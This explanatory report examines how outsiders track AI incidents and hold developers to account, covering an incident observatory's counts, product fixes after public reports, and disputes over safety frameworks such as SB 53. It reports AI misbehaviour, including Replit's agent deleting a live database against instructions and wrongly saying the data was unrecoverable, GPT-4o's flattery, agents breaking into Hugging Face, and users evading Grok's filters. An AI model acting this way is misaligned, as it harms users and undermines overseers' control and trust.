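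The collection can be useful even with some false reports. Britain's medicines regulator can't confirm every suspected side effect that patients report through its Yellow Card scheme either, but it uses the reports as signals of what to investigate. The Observatory's incidents can be used the same way, and they are fairly good evidence that certain behaviours happen outside the laboratory. A monthly total requires better data than either of these uses.

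### Did incidents really rise fivefold?

The Observatory counted 65 incidents in its first 32 days and 319 in its last 32, a 4.9-fold increase that day-to-day chance can't plausibly explain. But people might have been talking more about AI misbehaving, so Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the increase with two measures of general discussion. The number of posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and the number that mentioned AI and expressed a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. The share of screened posts with credible evidence therefore roughly tripled, from 0.2 to 0.6 percent.

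This is good evidence that something changed besides the volume of discussion. However, the comparison doesn't measure how much people used AI, and several popular coding models and agents, including OpenClaw, came out during those five months. A programmer who goes from asking a chatbot questions to running ten agents all day creates far more opportunities for something to go wrong, but doesn't necessarily post that much more often. Users may also have become better at recognising misbehaviour and saving the evidence. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that wider use, changes in reporting and changes in the models could each have contributed.

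Mengesha and colleagues separate the same three influences on any count of incidents:

incidents counted = amount of use × misbehaviour per use × share reported

Only the middle term shows whether AI systems are behaving worse. The table uses invented numbers to show four ways a count could rise from 60 to 300.

| Invented scenario | Agent tasks a month | Misbehaviour per million tasks | Share posted | Incidents counted |
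|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 10 million | 120 | 5% | 60 |
| More use | 50 million | 120 | 5% | 300 |
| Worse behaviour | 10 million | 600 | 5% | 300 |
| More use, better behaviour | 100 million | 60 | 5% | 300 |
| More use, more posting | 25 million | 120 | 10% | 300 |

In the fourth row, agents have become twice as reliable, but the count has still risen fivefold. An outsider who knows only the last column can't tell these cases apart, even though a regulator should respond to them very differently.

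Later figures make a steady rise look less likely. The Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 so far that year, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). That puts June at roughly 150 to 200, well below the 319 of February and March. If the method stayed the same, July's increase was largely a return to the earlier level. A growing proportion of incidents fell into the higher severity classes, which is more worrying than the total, though this trend depends on the same scoring.

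### Who knows the amount of use

Researchers can calculate incident rates for driverless cars because California publishes how many miles they drive. But *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that severe crashes are so rare that comparing safety takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. For other kinds of AI, researchers have to estimate use indirectly. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* estimates the use of deepfake software from the number of "stars" that programmers give it on the code-sharing site GitHub. This is a crude measure because some people who star the software never use it, and some users never star it.

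Companies hold better figures on AI use. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) explains that the businesses that host models and build applications on them receive the usage data. They keep it private by default because it could help competitors and because customers expect confidentiality. Governments could ask for totals, such as the amount of use in each industry, without seeing anyone's conversations. But companies can't supply complete usage figures for models that anyone can download, because people can run those on their own machines.

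Mengesha and colleagues tried to work around the problem by looking for conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. In the AI Incident Database they found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person. For 2025 they found 12, which they estimated to cover between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Only six of the 12 were individual cases, so nearly all of that estimate must come from the broader entries. One of these was based on a statement by OpenAI about its users, so a single company disclosure can evidently add more conversations to the estimate than all the cases found by reporters.

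Poor data can still show a trend if the bias stays constant. If reporters always covered one case in a hundred, twice as much coverage would mean twice as much harm. But news coverage and posting habits have both changed. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range is too wide, which is sensible advice for turning the Observatory's count into a rate.

### Who posts, and what stays out of sight

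Most of the people who posted the Observatory's 2026 cases were software developers using AI at work. Its published examples mostly involve products that programmers use, such as Claude Code, Gemini, OpenAI's Codex and OpenClaw. Ranking products by incident count would mostly show which ones are popular with programmers on X. It would show little about an AI system that answers patients' questions for a hospital.

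Companies that disclose their failures can also look worse than those that don't. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogues publicly disclosed failures of AI agents, warns that its counts depend on who publishes, so a vendor with a mature disclosure programme becomes more visible. Penalising companies based on such a list would give them a reason to disclose less.

Private business use is mostly invisible. An employee who sees an agent corrupt a client's records may break a contract by posting a screenshot, and the employer has little reason to publish it. Occasionally a failure is too big to hide, as when Kiro, an AI coding tool that Amazon's cloud division was using internally, deleted and rebuilt part of the division's systems and caused a 13-hour outage. The full details are still not public. Matias and Zhang (2026) note in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that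 many of the hundreds of thousands of agent tools available by early 2026 were for finance and business operations, where confidentiality is normal.

People harmed by an AI system's judgment of them often have no evidence to post publicly, because the system's output goes to the customer. One entry in the AI Incident Database concerns software from the company Eightfold that allegedly scored job applicants in secret on behalf of employers. Applicants who don't know they were scored can't post a screenshot of the result.

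The method is also weakest at detecting the behaviour it was built to find, because users can only post about a deception after noticing it. The Observatory's data therefore consist of deceptions that failed. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no clear cases of a model giving false reasons for its answers, and suggest that these may be too subtle for users to spot. If AI systems became better at concealment, the number of reported cases could fall even as the danger grew.

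Developers can search for such cases in their own records. *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) quotes Axios reporting that in September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which their models had behaved unexpectedly. By the time it published its July count, the Observatory had found only about 1,600 cases in 2026 across all developers. The companies may have used a looser definition than the Observatory, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

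## Have public reports changed AI products?

Outsiders can't tell how often AI systems go wrong, but a company can fix a reported fault without knowing how common it is. Public reports have led companies to retrain face-analysis software, withdraw a ChatGPT update and rebuild part of a coding agent, sometimes within days. Reports about Grok's sexualised images and about Waymo cars passing school buses have had slower and less certain results, even with regulators involved.

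### The face-analysis audits

The closest thing to a controlled comparison began with *Gender Shades* (2018), several years before ChatGPT. In it, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. The products came from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company that makes Face++. Researchers call such tests audits, but Buolamwini and Gebru were outsiders with the same access as any customer.

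Most standard collections of test photographs consisted largely of lighter-skinned men, so a product could score well on them and still fail on other people. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. About 45 percent of the members pictured were women, and 46 percent had darker skin. All three products they tested made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women.

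The researchers sent each company the results in December 2017, with the other companies' names removed, and published the results with all the names in February 2018. That August, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), adding Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each product's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

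| Company | Named in 2018? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 |

The average gap for the three named companies fell from 29.6 to 7.3 points. The two unnamed companies averaged 26.9 points, close to the named companies' original average. IBM released its new version 66 days after receiving the results, and Microsoft and Megvii took about six months.

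Nobody had tested Amazon's or Kairos's systems in 2017, so they may have been improving too, from a worse start. The researchers also didn't pick the named companies at random. But those companies improved most for darker-skinned women, the group the study had highlighted, with error rates falling by between 17.7 and 30.4 points. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the study when they announced their new versions. Publicity very probably made the improvements happen sooner, even if some would have come anyway.

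The second test also provided a check on the companies' own claims. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17 percent. IBM had counted only the answers to which its software assigned more than 99 percent confidence.

The improvements were narrow, however. *Saving Face* (2020) tested several products on a new set of photographs. By then, Amazon too had been publicly audited and had released an update. On the same task of guessing gender, the gap was 0.25 points for Microsoft and 0.50 for Amazon, but 19.1 for Clarifai, which neither earlier study had named. The paper suggests that companies may fix only the tasks on which outsiders have publicly tested them. A US government study of 189 face-recognition algorithms supports that worry. It tested a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person, and found that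 false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

IBM tried to make its training data more varied by building a collection of faces from Flickr photographs, but the people pictured had not agreed to be included.

The debate later shifted from how accurate the software was to whether police should have it. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, IBM left the face-recognition market. Amazon paused police use of its software for a year and later extended the pause indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police departments until Congress regulated it, and in 2022 it announced it would retire the feature that guessed gender. Campaigners and members of Congress had cited *Gender Shades* in letters about police use, so the research contributed to these decisions.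 But the companies stopped selling to police more than two years after the paper appeared and during mass protests, so the change can't be attributed mainly to the research.

In September 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic cropping seemed to favour white faces in photo previews, and they posted their own test pictures for others to try. Twitter's analysis found a small bias, and the company stopped using the algorithm for most previews, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025).

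### Two fixes within days

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. That weekend, users posted transcripts in which it praised absurd business plans and applauded people for stopping their medication. Readers could easily check for the fault by entering similar prompts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded on April 27 that the model had become too flattering, and the company began withdrawing the update the next day.

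Users who noticed the flattery could not see its cause. OpenAI explained in early May that it had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them, and the ratings had weakened the training signal that limited flattery. Some of the company's testers had felt before the release that the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because its standard tests looked good and users in a trial had liked it. None of the tests that could stop a release checked for flattery. OpenAI promised to add one that did, and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to delay a launch.

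Public pressure led OpenAI to withdraw an embarrassingly flattering update to GPT-4o, and the company did not bring it back. But users do not always ask for safer products. When OpenAI replaced the remaining, less extreme version with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they missed its warmth, which helped persuade the company to restore it for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. By then several families had sued the company, alleging that conversations with the model had contributed to relatives' suicides.

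The Replit case began with one customer, the software investor Jason Lemkin, who in July 2025 was using Replit's coding agent to build an application and posting about it daily on X. Although he had told the agent to change nothing without permission, it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that he could not recover the data, but he was able to recover it himself.

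Lemkin posted screenshots, including the agent's message that it had made a catastrophic mistake. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion within days and called it unacceptable, so nobody had to rely on the agent's message alone. Over a weekend, the company started separating customers' test databases from their live ones, so that an agent working on a test database could not damage live data. Shaffer Shane and colleagues cite the case as an example of a report first posted on X forcing a company to update its agent.

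Replit has since made the separation a standard part of its product. Other companies may not have learned from the incident. The two deletions described earlier, by Google's Antigravity and Amazon's Kiro, both happened after Lemkin's case.

OpenAI and Replit could each confirm the fault from their own records and fix it without outside help, and both had customers to lose. Lemkin also had an unusually large audience. Replit might have given a customer with 50 followers a refund without changing its database design.

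### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added an image-editing feature to its chatbot Grok on X, Musk's social network. Users soon found that Grok would edit photographs to undress the people in them. Victims and bystanders noticed almost at once because Grok posted many of the edited images publicly, in reply to users' requests.

That made the problem unusually easy for outsiders to verify. Computer Weekly reported that the research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week up to January 1, 2026, and found that 53 percent of the images showed people in "minimal attire". Of those images, 81 percent showed people who appeared to be women. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives a figure of at least 23,000 sexual images of children, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate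 estimated from a sample.

Musk's first public response was to laugh at the pictures, and he praised X's user growth while the pictures were spreading, according to Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*. On January 9, X limited Grok's image tool on the site to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could misuse it but did not stop the misuse. Ofcom, the British regulator of online safety, opened a formal investigation on January 12. By January 15, X had told the regulator that Grok's account on X could no longer make intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the step but kept its investigation open. X's promise covered only places where such images are illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026).

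xAI's new restrictions on Grok also did not hold. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users told it that the person had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, months after xAI's pledge, the magazine *WIRED* found sexualised fakes of famous women still on Grok's website, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports. Users had learned to describe what they wanted indirectly. Some of the material disappeared after *WIRED* asked about it, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the investigation. Removing images a journalist has found is much easier than changing what the software will produce. Canada's privacy commissioner had by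 then reached a preliminary view that xAI may have broken the law by not building in safeguards from the start, and had seen no evidence that the new restrictions worked.

Nearly a year later, none of the main official cases has produced a penalty. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, but by mid-October it had not issued even a provisional finding, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). While Ofcom was gathering evidence, it also could not act on images people made privately with the standalone Grok service, because Britain's Online Safety Act did not cover them, as Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains.

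Ofcom used its legal powers to require information from X, and found a fault that the public reports had missed: accounts without a verified age could sometimes open pornography meant only for adults. X fixed this immediately. The fault was not directly related to the Grok images that the public had reported.

In the European Union, large platforms must assess the risks their services create. X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual reports, and in one of them it classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok and that the European Commission should use its investigation to confirm this. That investigation was still pending in early December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle doubts that new prohibitions will help if regulators don't enforce existing ones.

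Two American states, Oregon and Virginia, went to court instead. In November they sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, alleging that it had deliberately given Grok weak safeguards to attract users. SpaceX replied that users had broken its rules and worked hard to get around its protections, which it said it had promptly tightened. It had sued one of those users in July. The company also sends tips about AI-generated abuse material to the American clearing house for such reports, but Dupré notes that more than 90 percent of them lacked the information needed to make them usable.

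### Waymo and the school buses

In 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a driverless Waymo car going around a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. American drivers must stop for either signal because children may be crossing. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary investigation that October.

The best evidence came from Austin, Texas, where the school district has cameras on its buses and documented 19 safety violations by Waymo cars. In one, a car paused and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Atlanta's public schools recorded six more violations. The cameras are present at every stop, and Waymo couldn't switch them off or withhold the recordings.

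In November 2025, Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at times when children were getting on and off buses. Waymo refused, but it changed its software and told NHTSA that every affected car had the fix by November 17. On December 10 it filed a recall, the legal procedure by which a manufacturer declares a safety defect and commits to a remedy.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether that remedy worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix was supposedly complete. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, and NHTSA has not yet concluded that the remedy failed.

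Most of the incidents came after the fix, but that period was also much longer. Schools had been open for about three months that autumn before November 17, and for about nine months between then and the new inquiry. If NHTSA had counted 20 incidents before the fix and 21 after it, to use invented numbers, the monthly rate would have fallen from about 6.7 to 2.3. The total number of incidents isn't public, so outsiders can't calculate the real rates. It is fairly clear that the first fix was incomplete, since the cars should not be passing stopped school buses at all, but it isn't clear whether the fix made them safer.

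Waymo had finished the software change three weeks before the recall, so the recall did not cause it. The recall was useful later because Waymo had formally declared a defect and a remedy, which let NHTSA ask a year afterwards whether the remedy had worked. Nobody had a similar formal basis for holding X to its January promise, and for months mainly journalists tested whether X was keeping it.

### Where publicity was enough

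| Case | Who noticed | Who confirmed it | Time to first change | What pushed the company | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Users | OpenAI | 3 days | Publicity | Update withdrawn; model retired from ChatGPT |
| Replit | One customer | Replit | Days | Publicity | Test and live databases separated |
| Grok | Users and victims on X | Researchers, journalists | About 2 weeks | Publicity, regulators, then lawsuits | Restrictions tightened but evaded; cases open |
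| Waymo | A video in Atlanta, bus cameras in Austin | School districts, NHTSA | Weeks after the federal inquiry opened | Regulator and recall | NHTSA reviewing the fix |

Publicity seems to have been enough to make OpenAI, Replit, Twitter and the face-analysis companies act. No regulator had ordered them to, though any of them may have worried about lawsuits or future laws. The changes were also in the companies' interest. More accurate face analysis is a better product, and programmers won't pay for an agent that deletes their work. OpenAI's interest in removing flattery is less clear, because users had rated the flattering model well, but it gave up little by withdrawing an update that was three days old.

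Stopping the abuse of Grok had a commercial cost, if the states are right that weak safeguards attracted users. It was also harder, because a filter has to recognise requests worded to deceive it. Regulatory action and bad publicity came at almost the same time in January, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects. X made its fullest promise three days after Ofcom opened its investigation, which suggests that the regulator influenced the company, but the British government and campaigners were also pressing X that week.

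Waymo had strong commercial reasons to stop its cars from passing school buses, so its difficulty in fixing the problem may have been technical. Publicity adds little when a company already wants to fix something and can't. The school district needed someone who could decide whether the cars should keep driving near buses in the meantime, and Waymo's refusal shows that the district could not decide this itself.

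### Reports that changed little

Four famous cases can't show how often public reports work, because people tend to remember the reports that led to changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users make 1,000 valid reports and companies fix the fault in 50 cases. Journalists cover 40 of those 50, because a company changing course is news, but only 40 of the 950 that companies ignored. Someone relying on the news coverage would find 80 cases and conclude that reporting works half the time, when the true rate is 5 percent.

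Some reports that were largely ignored still left a public record of a product's faults. In March 2024, the news site The Markup tested New York City's chatbot for advising small businesses. It told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, landlords they could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, and shops they could refuse cash. All three are illegal in the city. Anyone could repeat the questions, and other reporters did, with similar results. The mayor, Eric Adams, admitted that some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online. The city mainly added warnings telling people to check its answers. In January 2026, Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would shut it down, citing its cost as one reason.

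The Markup completed the first two steps of the chain, observing and verifying, about as well as an outsider can, and its report reached the people in charge. But the city ran the chatbot and was also the body that could most easily have ended it, and it had little reason to do so until the budget became a problem.

A report can also fail because the reporter and the developer disagree about what counts as a fault. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica used records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, to analyse COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black people as higher risk, compared with 23 percent of white people. Northpointe, the company that made the program, answered that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending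 whatever the defendant's race. Both claims were broadly right, and researchers later proved that no imperfect score can be equal in both senses when two groups reoffend at different rates.

Less than two months after ProPublica's report, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could keep using COMPAS at sentencing if they received written warnings about its limits. The report inspired a great deal of valuable research on fairness, but Northpointe kept selling COMPAS and defendants continued to receive scores.

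To estimate more fairly how often reports work, researchers could choose a list of reports before knowing their outcomes, then follow up every one. Raji and Buolamwini did this for three companies. The Observatory's 698 incidents would be a much larger starting list. Researchers could ask each developer whether it had heard of the problem and what it had done, then try to reproduce the fault. If the fault had disappeared, they would still have to find out whether the developer had responded to the report or had just replaced the model, as developers do every few months.

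## Can outsiders check what AI developers themselves do?

Anyone can test a chatbot's answers, but hardly anyone outside the company can watch a developer train a model, test it or use it internally. Outsiders have to compare what the developer promised with public evidence of what it did. This works fairly well for detecting late reports, broken numerical limits and unpermitted gas turbines, but much less well for checking internal safeguards. A prominent complaint about safeguards for an OpenAI model released in February 2026 relied heavily on OpenAI's own disclosures.

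### What developers leave in view

Developers make many of their checkable promises in safety frameworks. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI promises particular safeguards if a model reaches High, and if a model reaches Critical, it promises to halt development until it has worked out which safeguards would be good enough. Readers can compare these promises with each model's system card.

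Outsiders can use release dates to check whether a system card came out on time, and saved copies of web pages to see what a company has changed. ConductAtlas, a small tracking site, logged in *OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) that OpenAI had removed a title from a page and added a loading indicator. Most edits are probably this trivial, but in January 2024 the news site The Intercept noticed that OpenAI had deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy. OpenAI confirmed that it wanted to allow some national security work, and it did not restore the ban.

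Buildings are harder to change without anyone noticing than web pages are. A data centre needs land, a lot of electricity and usually several permits, and anyone with access to a small plane can photograph it.

To catch a broken promise, an outsider needs to know when the promise applies, what the company must then do, and what visible sign that would leave. A promise to publish a system card with every major release is easy to check because both the release and the card are public. A promise to apply certain safeguards before using a model widely inside the company is much harder to check because outsiders can't see the use or the safeguards.

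### How SB 53 made frameworks binding

Until 2026, no American law specifically required a developer to follow its own safety framework. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, changed that. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or started training a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

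These companies must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, third-party assessments and the dangers of the company's internal use of its models.

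The law requires the developer to describe its approach to each topic but largely lets it choose the approach. The developer can also rewrite the framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, has described the law as a low floor that lets developers adopt a plan of their choice and change it as needed, but not violate it or lie about it.

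With each new frontier model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of the other steps it took to fulfil the framework, which it can do in a system card. The developer can black out trade secrets and security details, but it must generally explain what kind of material it removed and keep the original for five years. It sends summaries of its risk assessments of internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services instead, and these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

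A company that breaks the framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for even the smallest company the duty covers, though a company could commit several violations. Only the state's attorney general can sue over a violation, so a watchdog that finds one can't take the company to court under SB 53.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about following the framework, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. It has no such exception for failing to follow the framework. A company that sincerely misread its own framework might therefore be excused for wrongly saying it complied, but still be in violation for not complying.

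### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

On February 5, 2026, five weeks after the law took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this threshold. But the model had passed all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, so the company could not rule it out and chose to be cautious. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less guarded, writing on X that this was the company's first model to hit "high", as Fortune (2026) reported.

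Within days the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated its own framework and therefore SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The dispute concerns safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to catch a model that deceives its developer, hides its abilities or sabotages research. OpenAI's answer depends on long-range autonomy, which its framework defines as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

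Three passages in the framework bear on the question:

| Passage | What it provides | Which side it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for a model that is High in cybersecurity | Misalignment safeguards are required "for large-scale internal deployment", with no mention of autonomy | Midas Project |
| The risk those safeguards address | "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that can get around OpenAI's controls could undermine its management of every other risk | OpenAI |
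| Response to long-range autonomy | A report on misalignment safeguards is required if the model is High or Critical in any tracked category | Unclear |

The third passage doesn't make clear whether every High model needs the report or only those that also have long-range autonomy.

OpenAI replied that it had meant the safeguards to apply only when both conditions were present. In the system card, it had already called the wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in later versions. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in indirect tests, that internal experts had confirmed this, and that the company was confident it had complied with the law.

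Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, answered that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. He thought OpenAI was calling its rule unclear instead of admitting that it had neither followed the rule nor changed it before the release. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group also thought that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before releasing the model.

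On the wording alone, the Midas Project has the better case. The list of required safeguards contains no condition about autonomy, and the phrase OpenAI relies on comes from the explanation of the risk. But OpenAI's reading isn't absurd. A model that loses its way after a few steps is unlikely to sabotage a research programme, so it would make sense to require these protections only once a model can work alone for long periods. The requirement was also uncertain before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published on Zach Stein-Perlman's watchdog site AI Lab Watch, said that High cybersecurity capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards.

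OpenAI's handling of missing evidence is harder to defend. It assumed the model was High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out. But it assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had not seen any, while conceding in the same system card that it had no robust test for it. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, the safeguards would have applied even on its own reading. The card also contains some evidence that the model may have had such autonomy. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that did pre-release testing, found that the model was still making new discoveries after tens of hours of work on difficult cybersecurity tasks. That doesn't prove the model could run a cyberattack by itself, but it is a reason for caution.

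Whether the safeguards existed is a much smaller part of the dispute. OpenAI wrote that it had been monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and that this would not be adequate for the kind of safeguards report its framework describes. An outsider could hardly have discovered that without OpenAI's admission. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's conduct with its promise because OpenAI had been fairly candid. A company that published a less detailed card would have given its critics less evidence.

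The complaint also reached the right enforcer, the attorney general's office. The office knew about it by the time Nolan asked for comment, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed. California sued OpenAI in November, but over a July break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes claims under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

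Johnston raised the complaint again after the break-in. The models involved had worked on their own for days, and he asked where the safeguards were now. That's a fair question about those models, but they were newer and more capable, so their behaviour can't show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

### A number, a date and a heat signature

The case against xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 was simpler. xAI published a safety policy in August 2025 and released the coding model shortly afterwards. The policy called for a dishonesty rate below 50 percent on MASK, a test of whether a model will state things it does not believe under pressure. xAI's own document on the model reported a rate of about 72 percent.

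AI Lab Watch pointed out the violation, and The Information reported it in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* (2025) the week California's governor signed SB 53. Stein-Perlman complained that xAI was breaking its policy and "trying to do so quietly". xAI could argue that a coding tool doesn't need to be as honest as a general chatbot, but that would be an argument for changing the policy. Because the policy contained a number and xAI published the result, identifying the breach required no interpretation. SB 53 was not yet in force, so the breach had no consequence under it.

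In 2023 Google promised the White House that it would publish reports on the abilities and limits of its significant new models. But it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, first to developers and paying subscribers on March 25, 2025, and within days to everyone. Journalists noticed, and Google published a short model card about three weeks after the release. Critics called it meagre, partly because it contained little about dangerous capabilities, and Google published more detail at the end of April. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its international safety commitments.

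Google argued that the March release was experimental and that it would publish a full report when the model became generally available. OpenAI made a similar argument that spring when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model was not a frontier model. Both companies decided for themselves which releases triggered the promise, and outsiders had no way to overrule them.

SB 53 narrows this gap but does not quite close it. A developer must now publish its report before or when it deploys a frontier model. But sharing a model mainly so that others can help develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment under SB 53. A company could try to describe an experimental release that way, although it would be difficult to persuade a judge that a release to millions of ordinary users was mainly for evaluation.

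Unlike the previous two cases, the Memphis case required outsiders to discover something that the company had not published. xAI opened its Colossus data centre there in 2024, before the local grid could supply all the power it needed, and brought in gas turbines to make up the difference. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and the air nearby was already poor. In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit to run 15 turbines.

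The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, photographed the site from the air that spring and counted 35 turbines. Memphis's mayor said only 15 were in use and the rest were in storage. A thermal camera can check that claim, though an ordinary photograph can't, because a turbine in storage is cold. Thermal images from April showed heat coming from 33 turbines.

The county health department had said that xAI could run temporary turbines for almost a year without a permit. The law center argued that federal law allowed no such exemption, and in June the civil rights organisation NAACP gave formal notice that it intended to sue. In July the county gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines, with limits on their emissions. By then xAI had started to remove other turbines as it got more power from the grid.

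The images disproved the claim that most of the turbines were idle and strengthened the legal threat. It is less certain that they reduced pollution, since xAI had said from the start that the turbines were temporary. The company then powered a second data centre with turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, again without permits at first. In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency made clear that such turbines are not exempt. Mississippi's regulators approved 41 of them in March, and the NAACP sued xAI in federal court in April.

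Still, this is the strongest evidence outsiders have produced about a developer's own conduct. xAI could not withhold the pictures or choose what they showed, and air pollution law already required permits, set limits and let private groups sue. SB 53 does not give watchdogs a right to sue. Thermal cameras can show that a data centre is running, but not what the company is training there or whether anyone has tested it.

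### Do public scorecards move companies?

Most people will never compare a safety framework with a system card. Scorecards do the reading for them and reduce it to a grade.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is probably the best-known outside check on AI developers. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that called for a pause in AI development in 2023. Twice a year, an independent panel of technical and governance experts grades leading AI companies in six areas. The latest edition covers nine companies. The index's stated aim is to create reputational pressure by making companies' practices visible and easy to compare. The panel uses public material and a survey of the companies. Five of the eight companies in the previous edition answered the survey, according to Fortune (2025).

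eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first in the index's summer 2026 edition with a C+ and a score of 2.66 out of 4, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. eWeek also cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs. The graders have roughly the same information as other outsiders, plus whatever the companies choose to tell them.

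An overall grade can hide a serious weakness. If the six areas counted equally, a company with a B in five of them and an F in the sixth would score 2.5, not far below Anthropic's score. In the December 2025 edition, every company received a D or an F for "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling systems smarter than people, but the top three still had overall grades of C or C+.

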